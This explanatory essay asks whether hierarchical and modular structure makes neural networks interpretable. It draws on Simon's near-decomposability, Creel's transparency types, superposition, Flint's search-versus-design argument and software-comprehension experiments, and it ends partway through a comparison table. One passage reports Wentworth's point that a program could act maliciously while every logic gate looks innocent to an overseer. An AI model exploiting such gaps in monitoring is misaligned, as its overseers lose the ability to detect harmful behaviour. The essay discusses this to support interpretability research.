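# Does hierarchical organisation make learned models interpretable?

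## What a hierarchical model is and what it means to understand one

A hierarchical model is a computer model that learns from data and has parts at several levels. The higher parts combine, select or direct the lower ones. Large programs are often organised in a similar way, and programmers come to understand them by reading one part at a time. Some researchers hope that people could understand a learned model in the same way.

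Luke Muehlhauser raised the underlying problem in 2013, in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.) He began from the common view that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, that a system people can inspect allows further checks, and that systems of logical rules are easier to inspect than neural networks. He then listed his doubts. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a 200-node Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them), but he asked whether 100,000 rules would still be easier to follow than 100,000 nodes. He also asked how much of a system's transparency is "intrinsic" and how much depends on the quality of the interface through which people inspect it. He left both questions open.

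The essay does not discuss hierarchy, but hierarchy is an obvious candidate answer to the question about size. Nobody needs to keep 100,000 parts in mind if they fall into 50 groups and one sentence can describe what each group does. That works only if the groups exist and the sentences are true. The question about inspection tools has since become more pressing, because people rarely look at a large network without one. The tool may even be another AI system. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 inspected small image-recognition networks, whose contents it received as plain text.

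### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. In the perceptron, a design from 1958, the neuron gives one if the sum exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. With two inputs, two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the neuron computes "A and B". With a threshold of 0.5, it computes "A or B", but someone who looks at the neuron sees only a few numbers in either case.

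Neurons form layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. A large language model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, has billions of weights or more. A training procedure starts from arbitrary values and gradually adjusts them to improve the outputs on a large set of examples. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes two things one might fail to understand: the function the network has learned and the process by which it learned that function. The hope that hierarchical models will be interpretable mostly concerns the learned function.

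### Modules and levels

A module is a part of a system that has a boundary and only limited links to the rest. In a hierarchy, several modules at one level together form a single module at the next, coarser level. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no definition of modularity that all fields accept, though the definitions share the idea that something can be broken down into smaller things. According to *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), some writers reserve the word "module" for parts that specialise in one domain, while others associate it with regularity, as when a network repeats the same unit many times. The definition used here is deliberately loose and leaves open whether a module has a job of its own, because experiments should settle that.

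A system that reads street signs in many languages, a kind of task that Sun and Guyon discuss, could be built from several modules. One module finds the text in a photograph. Another identifies the script and passes the picture to a recogniser for that script, such as Greek or Arabic. The script identifier is above the recognisers in the hierarchy because it selects among them. In the terms of *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), the recognisers perform computation and the identifier performs routing. A third function, aggregation, combines the outputs of several modules. It matters most under "soft" routing, where every module gets a score and the system blends all their outputs in proportion to the scores. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, now common among large language models, apply routing inside a single network. In some of their layers, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel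 sub-networks, called experts.

The interface between two modules is what one passes to the other, together with the rules it follows in doing so. If the script identifier passes the word "Arabic" to the recogniser, a person can read the interface. If it passes 500 activations instead, the recogniser can still use the interface, but nobody has written down what the activations stand for.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) treats architectural and emergent modularity as separate lines of research. Engineers draw the boundaries of architectural modules before training starts, for instance by adding a router. Emergent modules form during training, in networks where nobody has drawn boundaries. An analyst has to find out what each module does and, if the modules are emergent, where their boundaries are. The names that engineers give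 to architectural modules are of limited help, because training may reward only the final output of the whole system, and a module called "script identifier" could turn out to do something else.

This is why Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish modularity of structure from modularity of function. Structural modularity is the degree to which connections lie inside modules and not between them. The usual measure, *Q*, compares the share of connections inside modules with the share one would expect from random wiring. Take two modules of equal size in which every possible internal connection exists, along with a fraction *p* of the possible connections between them. Then

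*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*)).

*Q* is 0.5 when there are no connections between the modules, about 0.41 when a tenth of the possible connections between them are present, and zero when the modules have as many connections to each other as they have inside. Anyone with the wiring diagram can calculate *Q* without running the network.

Functional specialisation is the degree to which a module performs one identifiable job that other modules do not. It cannot be determined from the wiring alone. For example, two recognisers with no connection between them could each learn to read both Greek and Arabic, in which case *Q* would be at its maximum even though neither recogniser was specialised. Béna and Goodman draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor to describe full specialisation. A fully specialised module would carry out only part of the overall task, respond only to certain kinds of input, and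 have restricted access to information outside itself, and damage to it would leave the other modules working. A real module may meet only some of these conditions, so specialisation is a matter of degree and also depends on what one measures.

### What it means to understand a model

Interpretability, as Barez and colleagues define it, goes beyond watching a model's outputs: researchers try to find out what the model has learned and what makes it act in the way it does. This leaves open what a person would know at the end of a successful effort. Philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), answers that there are three different things to know:

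- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Many different programs can realise the same one.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

(Creel's "functional" and "structural" have nothing to do with functional specialisation and structural modularity.)

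Someone can know a program's algorithm without knowing its code or what happened during a particular run. Suppose a scientist wants the area under a curve and calls a ready-made Python integration function. She knows the algorithm, which cuts the area into narrow strips and adds them up, but she has never seen the code, which other people wrote. Creel notes that such functions accept several types of data and may not treat them as the programmer expects, in which case the scientist gets a wrong number and no error message. She also couldn't learn from the algorithm or the code that a cosmic ray had flipped a bit in the computer's memory during this run. This does happen, and teams that send telescopes up on balloons use special circuits because of it. A technician with a complete log of the run might be able to point to the flipped bit without knowing what the program was for.

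The analyst of a neural network is often more like the technician. Given the weights and an input, the analyst can follow every activation in a small network through to the output. Creel grants that this is a kind of knowledge, but it does not reveal the algorithm, explain why the network classified the picture correctly, or show how much each neuron contributed to the result.

Another philosopher, Paul Humphreys, had argued that a complex model becomes transparent once people can break it down into modular steps, each acceptable both by itself and in combination with the others. Knowledge of the overall algorithm would then follow. Creel disagrees. People can break any program into steps by tracing its execution, so being able to do this means little. Checking all the steps of a long computation could take more than a human lifetime, and a person who had checked them all might still not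 see how they interact to produce the result. Creel asks for knowledge of how the components relate to one another, like that in a software architect's diagram. She thinks a diagram of a deep neural network's components would be insufficient because they are tiny, simple and extremely numerous. But her objection is to a diagram of neurons. A diagram of a few dozen modules might fare better if each box stood for something definite.

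Researchers who study the internal workings of networks tend to use a more practical standard. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) take understanding a network to mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. They describe three steps: decomposing the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. If a test fails, researchers revise the hypotheses or the decomposition. Built-in modules provide a candidate decomposition, but it may be a poor one, and researchers still have to form and test hypotheses about what the parts do.

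The tests should establish faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and the computation that the model performs. An explanation can be convincing, and even predict outputs, without being faithful. Creel's example is LIME, a program that explains single decisions of other programs. If a medical system diagnoses flu, LIME may give the doctor a list of reasons such as sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. The list describes how the system behaves for very similar patients, but the system itself weighed hundreds or thousands of small factors and never drew up a list of symptoms. Creel still counts LIME as a gain in transparency because doctors can use the list and may spot an absurd symptom in it, but the gain is small for someone who wants to know how the system works.

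### Obstacles and tools

The main obstacle to interpreting single neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of programming code and proper names. One cannot tell from its activation alone which of these was in the text. A module can be polysemantic too.

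A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", and a layer has as many dimensions as it has neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a minimal example in which a single number stores two features. The number is +1 if only the first is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. It is also 0 if both are present, so it can't distinguish both from neither. But if each feature occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur together in only one out of ten thousand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their best-known picture shows five features stored in only two dimensions, as the points of a pentagon.

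Neurons can also be polysemantic simply because features are not aligned with them, even when there is room for each feature. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the two neurons that carry them, both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating the coordinates back separates the features completely. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence that a network has no modules. Saha and colleagues add that superposition does not settle the question either, because how features share space is a separate issue from whether one computation can be disrupted without disrupting another.

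Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo superposition. An SAE is a second, small network trained on the activations of the first. It has to reproduce them from a large set of learned features, only a few of which may be active at a time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to name it. Any clarity gained this way comes partly from the SAE, which is the situation raised in the MIRI essay.

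Probing tests for a property chosen in advance, such as the length of a sentence. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict that property from the activations of a layer or module. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. A different kind of probe might also succeed where the first one failed.

In ablation, researchers test whether a model uses a part by switching it off and seeing which abilities suffer. A single result is hard to interpret because if removing module A harms arithmetic but not spelling, arithmetic may just be the more fragile skill. A double dissociation, in which removing A harms only arithmetic and removing B harms only spelling, is therefore more informative. Béna and Goodman warn that even this can mislead about causes when researchers damage only one part at a time. For instance, if either of two modules can do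 a job alone, switching off one of them causes no loss.

Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale. The lowest level is that a feature is present in the activations, which a probe can show. The second-highest is that the feature causally affects behaviour, which requires ablation or a similar intervention to show. The highest is mechanistic faithfulness, which requires an explanation to predict how the model's internals and behaviour will respond to changes that were not used to produce the explanation.

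## Arguments from theory: when understood parts make an understood whole

Studying a system part by part helps only if an analyst can examine each part separately and then combine the results. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described a kind of system for which this works. Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI research, was writing about firms, cells and molecules. By a hierarchy he meant any system made of subsystems that are themselves made of subsystems, whether or not one subsystem controls the others.

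### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon's main example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in hours, but across the building in days. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe temperatures throughout the building.

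The proof comes from Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, write the condition as follows, for a system that changes step by step according to a linear rule:

**x**(*t* + 1) = *A* **x**(*t*), where *A* = *A*₀ + *εC*.

Here **x**(*t*) lists the state of every part at time *t*, and *A* is a table of how strongly each part influences every other. *A*₀ contains only the influences inside blocks. *C* may contain influences of any kind, but the small number *ε* scales them down. For any margin of error, there is an *ε* small enough that the system behaves at first like a set of separate blocks, and later like a much smaller system with one variable per block.

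Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. In every round, a cubicle's new temperature is 59% of its own old temperature, 40% of that of the other cubicle in its room and 1% of that of the cubicle across the wall between the rooms. The cubicles start at 30 and 10 degrees in one room, and at 14 and 6 in the other. After three rounds, the cubicles within each room differ by less than 0.2 degrees, while the room averages are still 19.7 and 10.3. From then on, the averages give every cubicle's temperature to within 0.1 degrees. The gap between the averages shrinks by 2% a round and is down to 1.3 degrees after a hundred rounds. If the wall conducted heat as well as the partitions between cubicles do, the temperatures would even out between the rooms about as fast as within them, and there would be no period in which the room averages were a useful summary.

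*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) states the result for random processes, where the table gives the probability of moving from one part to another. The part of a block where the process started stops mattering after a fairly short time, and the block it started in stops mattering much later.

Simon's account combines two properties that Shpak and colleagues separate. A system is decomposable if its variables fall into groups that interact mainly among themselves. It is aggregable if a few summary variables are enough to predict their own future values. Neither property implies the other, so a module with a clear boundary may be hard to summarise if its effect on its neighbours depends on fine details of its internal state.

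### How much work hierarchy saves

A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs, and an analyst who knows nothing about the structure has to consider a possible interaction in each. Suppose the parts fall into ten blocks of ten, with one link between each pair of blocks. Each block has 45 internal pairs, 450 in total, and there are 45 pairs of blocks. That leaves 495 possible interactions to examine, a tenth of the original number.

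Adding more levels reduces the work further. The MIRI essay discusses systems with 100,000 parts, which form about five billion pairs. If the parts are in groups of ten, those groups are in larger groups of ten, and so on up to a single group at the fifth level, just under 500,000 links remain. A hierarchy of this kind with *n* parts has 5(*n* − 1) links, so the work grows in proportion to the number of parts instead of its square.

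This calculation replaces the 4,500 pairs of parts that belong to different blocks with 45 links between blocks. If all these pairs interact, the analyst saves no work unless one summary can stand in for the hundred interactions between each pair of blocks. A single well-connected block can also add many links. Simon had to make an exception for consumption in his description of the economy, because it has strong links to most other sectors. If each of the ten parts in one block had a link to each of the 90 parts outside it, the block would have 900 external links instead of nine, and the total would rise from 495 to 1,386.

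Counting pairs also ignores joint effects. In a neuron that computes "A and B", the effect of A depends on B, and someone who studied each input separately would miss this. Such an effect involves three parts, the two inputs and the neuron, and a hundred parts form 161,700 groups of three.

Finally, the analyst has to know where the blocks are. There are more than 10⁸⁵ ways to divide a hundred parts into ten blocks of ten, and finding the best division is infeasible except in very small systems. *Stochastic Data Clustering* (Meyer and Wessell, 2010) measures how good a division into two blocks is by the share of the total weight that lies between the blocks. In the example of the two rooms, this share is 1%. (For two modules of equal weight, the modularity measure *Q* is 0.5 minus this share.) Meyer and Wessell warn that no particular value makes a system "nearly uncoupled", so the share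 is useful only for comparing divisions or systems. Their method applies Simon and Ando's theory in reverse. It lets a process run for a while, then groups parts whose values have become nearly equal. In the example, one could work out which cubicles share a room from the thermometers alone.

### Do trained networks meet the conditions?

The theorem does not apply directly to most neural networks. It concerns linear systems that settle over many steps, whereas a typical network has nonlinear neurons and passes its input through a fixed number of layers. The nonlinearity matters because it can give a weak link a large effect. For example, if the other inputs to a perceptron with a threshold of 1.5 add up to 1.49, a weak connection that contributes another 0.02 switches the output from zero to one.

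Links between modules may also carry little information yet have strong effects. The script identifier in a sign-reading system may pass on only the word "Arabic", but that word determines which recogniser runs. Similarly, in ordinary software, one number passed to a function can change everything the function does. Such links are manageable because little information crosses them and people know what it means. So Simon's idea of a summary carries over to networks, but his physical reason for expecting one, that interactions between blocks are weak, often doesn't.

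Simon expected nearly decomposable systems to be common in nature, though he conceded that they are "vanishingly few" among all thinkable systems. He explained why with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the phone interrupts Tempus, his partly assembled watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. If an interruption comes once in every hundred parts, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Complex things that have had time to evolve are therefore likely to have stable subassemblies. The parable gives much less reason to expect modules in a neural network, because a half-trained network keeps what it has learned when training stops.

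Even in biology, near-decomposability depends on the process. Shpak and colleagues found that many models of evolution separate into the fast and slow changes Simon and Ando described if genes change only by single mutations at a low rate. This separation appears hard to achieve once organisms also recombine their genes. In the social sciences, *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls Simon's view of social complexity significantly incomplete by the standards of later theorists of complex adaptive systems, and notes that he still held it in 1996.

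If some important systems are complex without being hierarchical, Simon suggested, people may largely fail to notice or understand them, because following all the interactions would exceed human memory and computing capacity. The world might then look hierarchical partly because its hierarchical parts are the ones people can grasp. Simon thought evolution explained at least half of the pattern, but he left the rest open.

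### Why understood parts may not add up

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that interpretability does not compose, meaning that someone can understand all the low-level parts of a system and how they fit together without understanding the whole. His example is a person who understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, how to write machine code and a compiler, and how to program and train a neural network in Python. That person still does not know what is going on inside the trained network.

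The example shows that understanding the parts is not always enough to understand the whole. This matters for plans to hire thousands of researchers to each interpret one small circuit of a network, because the smaller the circuits, the more of the difficulty lies in combining the results. Wentworth makes the same point about oversight, arguing that someone could watch every logic gate in a computer and confirm that each did nothing suspicious while the program as a whole did something malicious.

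The person in the example has not looked at the weights, which the training code does not specify, but Creel's objection to step-by-step checking applies to the weights too. The example does not show whether larger pieces, chosen for the purpose, would be easier to combine.

The main reply is that people can choose to put parts together so that the whole stays understandable, as they have with semiconductor factories, the tens of millions of lines of code in the Linux kernel, and military operations involving millions of people. On this view, the remaining work is more engineering than research, and the danger is that equally powerful systems that nobody understands may be much easier to build.

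The rejoinder is that people do not understand large engineered systems very well. Their high-level descriptions of these systems fall short of firm guarantees. It is also easy to describe a neural network at a high level ("it learns from examples"), but that does not help anyone decide whether the network is safe. The strength of this objection depends on what the understanding is for. Knowledge that lets a team repair the Linux kernel is real knowledge, even if it cannot rule out a hidden flaw. Ruling out rare dangerous behaviour in a model requires more, so the success of large engineering projects is weaker evidence for that purpose than it first appears.

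Understanding the parts is sometimes unnecessary. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following individual molecules. If neural networks had similar summary variables, researchers could understand a whole network before understanding its parts. They would still have to find those variables, which might not match the network's modules.

### Does anyone understand a laptop?

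In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Daniel Filan hopes that people will understand AI systems well enough to avoid deploying dangerous ones. His proposal led to a dispute about what such understanding would require. A critic with long training in computer science said that he did not understand how a laptop's mechanisms work, and would be shocked if anyone could explain how it loads a website all the way down to the logic gates. Yet engineers build laptops to be understood, and good teaching materials exist for them, neither of which is true of neural networks.

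Filan replied that no single person needs to understand everything, as long as the developers understand the intermediate subsystems and how these combine, and someone is responsible for each level below. By that standard, laptops are transparent to the companies that make them. The critic accepted this and withdrew the example. He had meant to show that such understanding is hard, and did not think one person had to have all of it.

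The two sides had also imagined different ways of getting a modular network. Developers could build small modules, understand them, and then use them to build larger ones, much as laptops were developed. But training modules one at a time may produce a worse model than training the whole system together. Alternatively, developers could train the whole network with some pressure towards modularity and study it afterwards, like people who find a finished laptop before anyone has invented one. A compromise would be to train a moderately capable network as a whole, work out what its modules do, and reuse them in a more capable one.

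Cost was the other point of disagreement. In a rough calculation from around 2020, the critic estimated that researchers had spent ten person-years, or about $2.5 million, on understanding one image classifier, which is 50,000 times the roughly $50 it cost to train. Much of that money went on learning how to do such work, and AI systems can now do some of it, so the figure is a poor guide to present costs. How effort grows with network size matters more. If the network divides cleanly into modules, effort might grow in proportion to size, as in the counting example. The critic expected faster growth, because modules that people can interpret are hard to find even when they exist.

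Errors in understanding can also build up. Every summary omits something, and a chain of summaries may omit a detail that matters. Filan suggested retraining each module to match its description more closely, hoping that the remaining errors would be unrelated and would make the system worse at its job but not catastrophic. The critic answered that a description that good could replace the module, and doubted that such descriptions usually exist.

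### Design and search

In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint (2020) argues that laptops are easier to understand than neural networks because of how engineers design things. Engineers alternate between construction, in which they put materials together until something works, and factorisation, in which they rearrange the result into pieces that people can describe briefly. For example, a programmer might write one long function and later move part of it into a separate function, described as "give it an objective and a starting point, and it returns the minimum". Other programmers can then use that function without remembering how it works.

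Flint calls a description of an artefact a "helpful story" if it is both simple and accurate. It is accurate if people can treat the artefact as being as simple as the story says without being harmed or surprised. An artefact together with a helpful story is an abstraction layer. Flint defines a comprehensible artefact recursively, as an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artefacts, with only a limited amount of "glue" between the parts and the whole. Without the limit on glue, someone could describe each of a million neurons accurately, call everything else glue and declare the network comprehensible.

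A car comes close to meeting the definition, since its engine, wheels and transmission each have a manual and consist of parts that engineers can explain. A tree doesn't, though biologists have studied trees for centuries. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs is an abstraction layer, because "it takes a picture and returns a label" is a helpful description, but nobody can explain the parts one level down, so it is not a comprehensible artefact.

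Flint describes training as search, which is construction without factorisation. He argues that comprehensible networks are a tiny fraction of those that perform a task well. Even if training started from a comprehensible network, each step would probably lead away from it unless training rewarded comprehensibility. To show why comprehensibility matters, he imagines a network that sorts lists of whole numbers and has passed every test. He still would not trust it with lives at stake, because the tests covered only lists up to a certain length and numbers up to a certain size. He would want to take the network apart and write down what each piece does.

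Flint's contrast between design and search is too sharp in some places. Biological evolution is a form of search, and it produced cells and organs. Flint accepts this but replies that modules are only half of what people need, and that the other half is the stories about them. Designed systems can also be hard to understand. Konrad Hinsen observes in a blog post about Simon's paper that the architecture Simon described is not common in software and that today's development tools don't seem to support it. Over twenty years of improvements, human programmers produced a function in the database program MySQL that is more than 1,500 lines long, refers to hundreds of variables, and runs in the inner loop of almost every query that reads data. And if someone sent Isaac Newton a pile of smartphones, he would need the documentation and a great deal of background knowledge to work out how they function,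 even if they were well designed.

Some tasks may have no short explanation. Networks can turn a picture of a horse into a picture of a zebra, which probably takes more detailed knowledge of how the two animals look than a person can hold in mind at once. In that case, people could understand each small piece of the network and the general principle of its training without understanding how the pieces together do the task. People can also trust a program without understanding it. A formal proof of correctness would be enough for a sorting program even if nobody could follow the code, but such a proof needs a precise definition of success, which few of the tasks that people give to neural networks have.

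One remedy is to train a network and its story together. Flint discusses a medical network that researchers trained so that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, would approximate its outputs. In one task the tree agreed with the network in 85–90% of test cases. Flint found this disappointing, since the training had shaped only the outputs and the tree did not describe the network's internal structure. A search for pairs of networks and stories would have the same weakness unless it included a check that the story was faithful. In *Intentional design*, the interpretability company Goodfire proposes the broader remedy of putting more intelligence into the training process. It compares this change to the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering. More control over what a network learns would help with Flint's problem only if it also produced parts that people could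 describe.

### The case for studying interfaces first

If a network contains modules, there is an argument for studying the messages between them first. Suppose a customer orders statues from an artist. If there are only a few possible statues, the two can number them. If there are millions, it is easier to describe a statue by its features, such as how many figures it has and how tall each one is. Either way, each message must mean the same thing in every order, and when there are many possible messages, they are likely to have a regular structure. The same applies to two modules that cooperate inside a network, so training should lead them to a consistent format.

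An analyst who worked out the format could read every message in it, including new ones, just as someone who learned an unknown programming language could read a hundred programs written in it without decoding each one separately. The analyst would gain even more if several modules used the same format. There is some reason to expect this, because when a module starts to exchange information with two others, it may be easier for it to adopt the format they already use than to establish a new one. In the example with ten blocks, the analyst might then have to decode one format instead of 45.

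Interfaces would also be good places to intervene. Changing a weight deep inside a module can have unforeseen side effects, whereas changing a message should affect only the modules that receive it. Software engineers design for this through information hiding, which keeps a module's internal decisions out of its interface.

The argument depends on the network having modules, and the MySQL function shows that a program can work without clear boundaries. Even where boundaries exist, modules may communicate in a format that is stable but not simple. Many features can overlap in it, and training never rewards making it readable. The messages also need a stable meaning only on inputs like those in the training data. Even natural language is an imperfect interface, since it can be hard to explain what you want. And someone who can read the messages knows what a module received and sent, but may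 still not know how it computed one from the other.

### Which premises researchers can test

Anyone with a network's weights can calculate what share of them crosses a proposed boundary and compare it with the share for other boundaries. Ablation is a necessary check because a small weight can have a large effect.

A different experiment, the interchange intervention, tests whether a summary of a module is good enough. If the summary describes the module's output in the same way for two inputs, the two outputs should be interchangeable. A researcher can run the network on one input, insert the output that the module produced for the other, and see whether the final answer changes. The same method can test an interface. If certain activations mean "Arabic", inserting them while the network processes a picture of a Greek sign should send the picture to the Arabic recogniser. A summary can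 fail this test even when the module's boundary is real, for example because an expert in a language model holds several specialisations in superposition and the summary covers only one.

Finding out how much glue people can cope with takes experiments in which programmers try to understand real code. Training networks with and without a reward for modularity would test Flint's claim that search leads away from comprehensible structure. Simon's suspicion that people overlook systems without hierarchy is the hardest to examine, because when analysts find no modules in a trained network, there may be none, or their methods may have missed them. To tell which, researchers can try the same methods on systems they built themselves, whose structure they already know.

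## Experiments and field studies on how people understand modular software

Programmers have divided software into modules for more than half a century, and researchers have repeatedly tested whether this helps people understand it. The readers in these tests had major advantages over someone who analyses a neural network, because their code contained meaningful names and a person had written every line for a reason. If modules only sometimes help people understand such code, they are unlikely to be enough to make a trained network understandable.

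### Two ways to divide one program

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), software engineer David Parnas listed three expected benefits of modular programming: separate teams could write the modules, programmers could change one module without changing the others, and people could study the system one module at a time. He noted, however, that the usual examples of problem systems were already highly modular, so something had to be wrong with where their module boundaries were drawn.

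His example is a program that makes an index. For every line of text, it repeatedly moves the first word to the end to produce all the "circular shifts" of the line, then sorts the shifts of all lines alphabetically. "Gone with the Wind" also becomes "with the Wind Gone", "the Wind Gone with" and "Wind Gone with the", so a reader can find the title under any of its words.

Parnas's first design follows the steps of the work. One module reads and stores the lines, the next finds the shifts, a third sorts them and a fourth prints them, while a fifth runs the others in order. The modules exchange data through shared tables. For instance, the input module packs characters into memory four at a time, and all the other modules depend on this format.

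In the second design, only one module depends on how the program stores its lines. The others obtain characters by calling functions such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r*. The module for circular shifts offers similar functions, and the code that calls them doesn't depend on whether the module stores the shifts or computes them on demand. Parnas calls this principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the others, preferably one that is difficult or likely to change.

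Parnas considered five plausible changes to the program, such as a different way of packing characters. In the second design, each change affects one module. In the first, only a change of input format stays within one module, and two of the other four affect every module. The first design is also harder to read, because the tables the printing module uses make sense only to someone who knows how the earlier modules work. Parnas thought people could understand this design only as a whole. He thought this was not true of the second design, but he called that his "subjective judgment" and did not test it on readers.

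He added that the two programs could be identical once assembled into runnable code. They may use the same algorithms and store data in the same way, since the module boundaries matter only in the versions that people read and change. Someone who had only the running program could not tell which design it came from. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find *the* modules of a trained network, because two divisions could both fit the computation while only one made it easy to understand.

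Parnas also distinguished hierarchy from clean division into modules. He called a program hierarchical if its modules can be ordered so that each uses only those below it. An advantage of this structure is that people can remove the upper levels and still have something useful. But a program could be hierarchical and still expose its important design decisions in every interface. The sign-reading system from the first section resembles Parnas's first design in that its modules are successive steps. Its levels alone would not let people understand each module separately.

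### Modular and undivided code

Woodfield, Dunsmore and Shen (1981), in *The Effect of Modularization and Comments on Program Comprehension*, tested how the way a program is divided affects readers' understanding. They gave 48 experienced programmers eight versions of one program and a quiz of twenty questions. The program was either undivided or divided into functional, super or abstract data type modules, and each version came with or without comments. An abstract data type combines some data with the functions for using it, much like Parnas's line-storage module. Readers of that version did significantly better than readers of any other, and comments also helped. This result fits Parnas's view that the kind of division matters, but the study used only one program and about six readers for each version.

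In four experiments by Tim Korson and Vijay Vaishnavi, seven people from industry and nine students modified programs of about 900 lines, in either a modular or an undivided version. *Modular vs. monolithic programs* (2019), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, reanalysed how long they took. The difference between the versions was about twice as large as the difference between people, or 1.5 times as large when two very slow participants were excluded. In most such experiments, the differences between people are larger than the effect of any technique.

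John Daly and colleagues repeated one of the four experiments in 1994, with students only, and found no significant difference between modular and undivided code. The students took longer with the undivided code, but only by about half the standard deviation between people. Daly's students were slower than Korson's subjects on the modular version and faster on the undivided one, which a general difference in ability can't explain. Shape of Code points out that nobody knows how good Korson's modular programs were, or whether the undivided ones were deliberately tangled.

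*An Experiment on the Effects of Modularity on Code Modification and Understanding* (Tempero, Blincoe and Lottridge, 2023) measured how well students could change and understand a Java program. Forty students had 30 minutes to change the order in which the program listed its results. One prominently placed line determined the order in the more modular design, while the less modular design used ten lines in the middle of a 65-line method (a function that belongs to a class, the basic unit of a Java program). Nine of the 20 students given the more modular design completed the change, compared with three of the 20 given the other. But on four questions about which classes and methods ordered and displayed the output, students with the more modular design averaged 2.4 correct answers, compared with 3 for the other group.

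Neither difference is well established. The statistical test that Tempero and colleagues used gives a 3.8% chance of a gap in completion this large if the design made no difference. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small groups, gives about 8%. The corresponding figure for the quiz is 7%. The less modular design also had fewer classes to choose from, and a researcher had picked the two designs for how well they suited this task.

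Eleven students answered every question about the less modular design correctly, but only three of them managed to change it. One student made the change to the more modular design without answering any question correctly. Information hiding is meant to make this possible by letting people change one part without knowing the rest. As with the Linux kernel, such partial knowledge is enough to maintain a system but not to rule out dangerous behaviour.

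Modular code also tends to have shorter methods. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* (2026) found that the number of lines in a method correlates strongly with earlier measures of comprehension, so some of the effects that earlier studies attributed to other properties may be due to length.

These experiments could understate how much modules help people understand large systems, because a person can read 900 lines from beginning to end but not several million. Parnas admitted that a good programmer could write his index program in a week or two, and that none of the difficulties that motivate modular programming matter at that size.

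### Does a deeper hierarchy help or hinder?

Another group of experiments varied the number of levels in an inheritance hierarchy. Inheritance, a feature of many programming languages, lets one class reuse the code of another. A class "Student" might inherit a name and an address from "Person" and add a list of courses. The upper classes don't direct the lower ones the way a router directs experts, but the reader has a similar problem because the behaviour of one class may come from several levels.

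*Evaluating inheritance depth on the maintainability of object-oriented software* (Daly, Brooks and colleagues, 1996) compared programs with three or five levels of inheritance to equivalent programs with none. *Experimental assessment of the effect of inheritance on the maintainability of object-oriented systems* (Harrison and colleagues, 2000) made the same comparisons with other tasks. *A Controlled Experiment on Inheritance Depth as a Cost Factor* (Prechelt, Philippsen and colleagues, 2003) used three versions of one program, with zero, three and five levels. It also describes a small replication by Cartwright. In each study, the "flat" version has no inheritance and repeats the shared code in every class that needs it.

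| Study | Subjects | Task and measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daly and colleagues, three levels | About 30 per experiment | Add a class to a program of 250–370 lines; time | Three levels significantly quicker than flat |
| Daly and colleagues, five levels | 31 | Add a class to a program of 700–1,000 lines; time | Five levels slower than flat, but not significantly |
| Cartwright, three levels | 10 undergraduates | Add a class to a program of 320–370 lines; time | Flat version took 40% less time |
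| Harrison and colleagues, three and five levels | Undergraduates | Predict outputs, draw the hierarchy and locate changes, on paper in 45 minutes; correctness | Flat easier to modify than either; easier to understand than three levels, but no different from five |
| Prechelt and colleagues, three and five levels | 57 graduate and 58 undergraduate students | Correct date handling and add displays in a program of 1,200–2,500 lines; time and correctness | Neither significantly quicker than flat, except five levels in one task |

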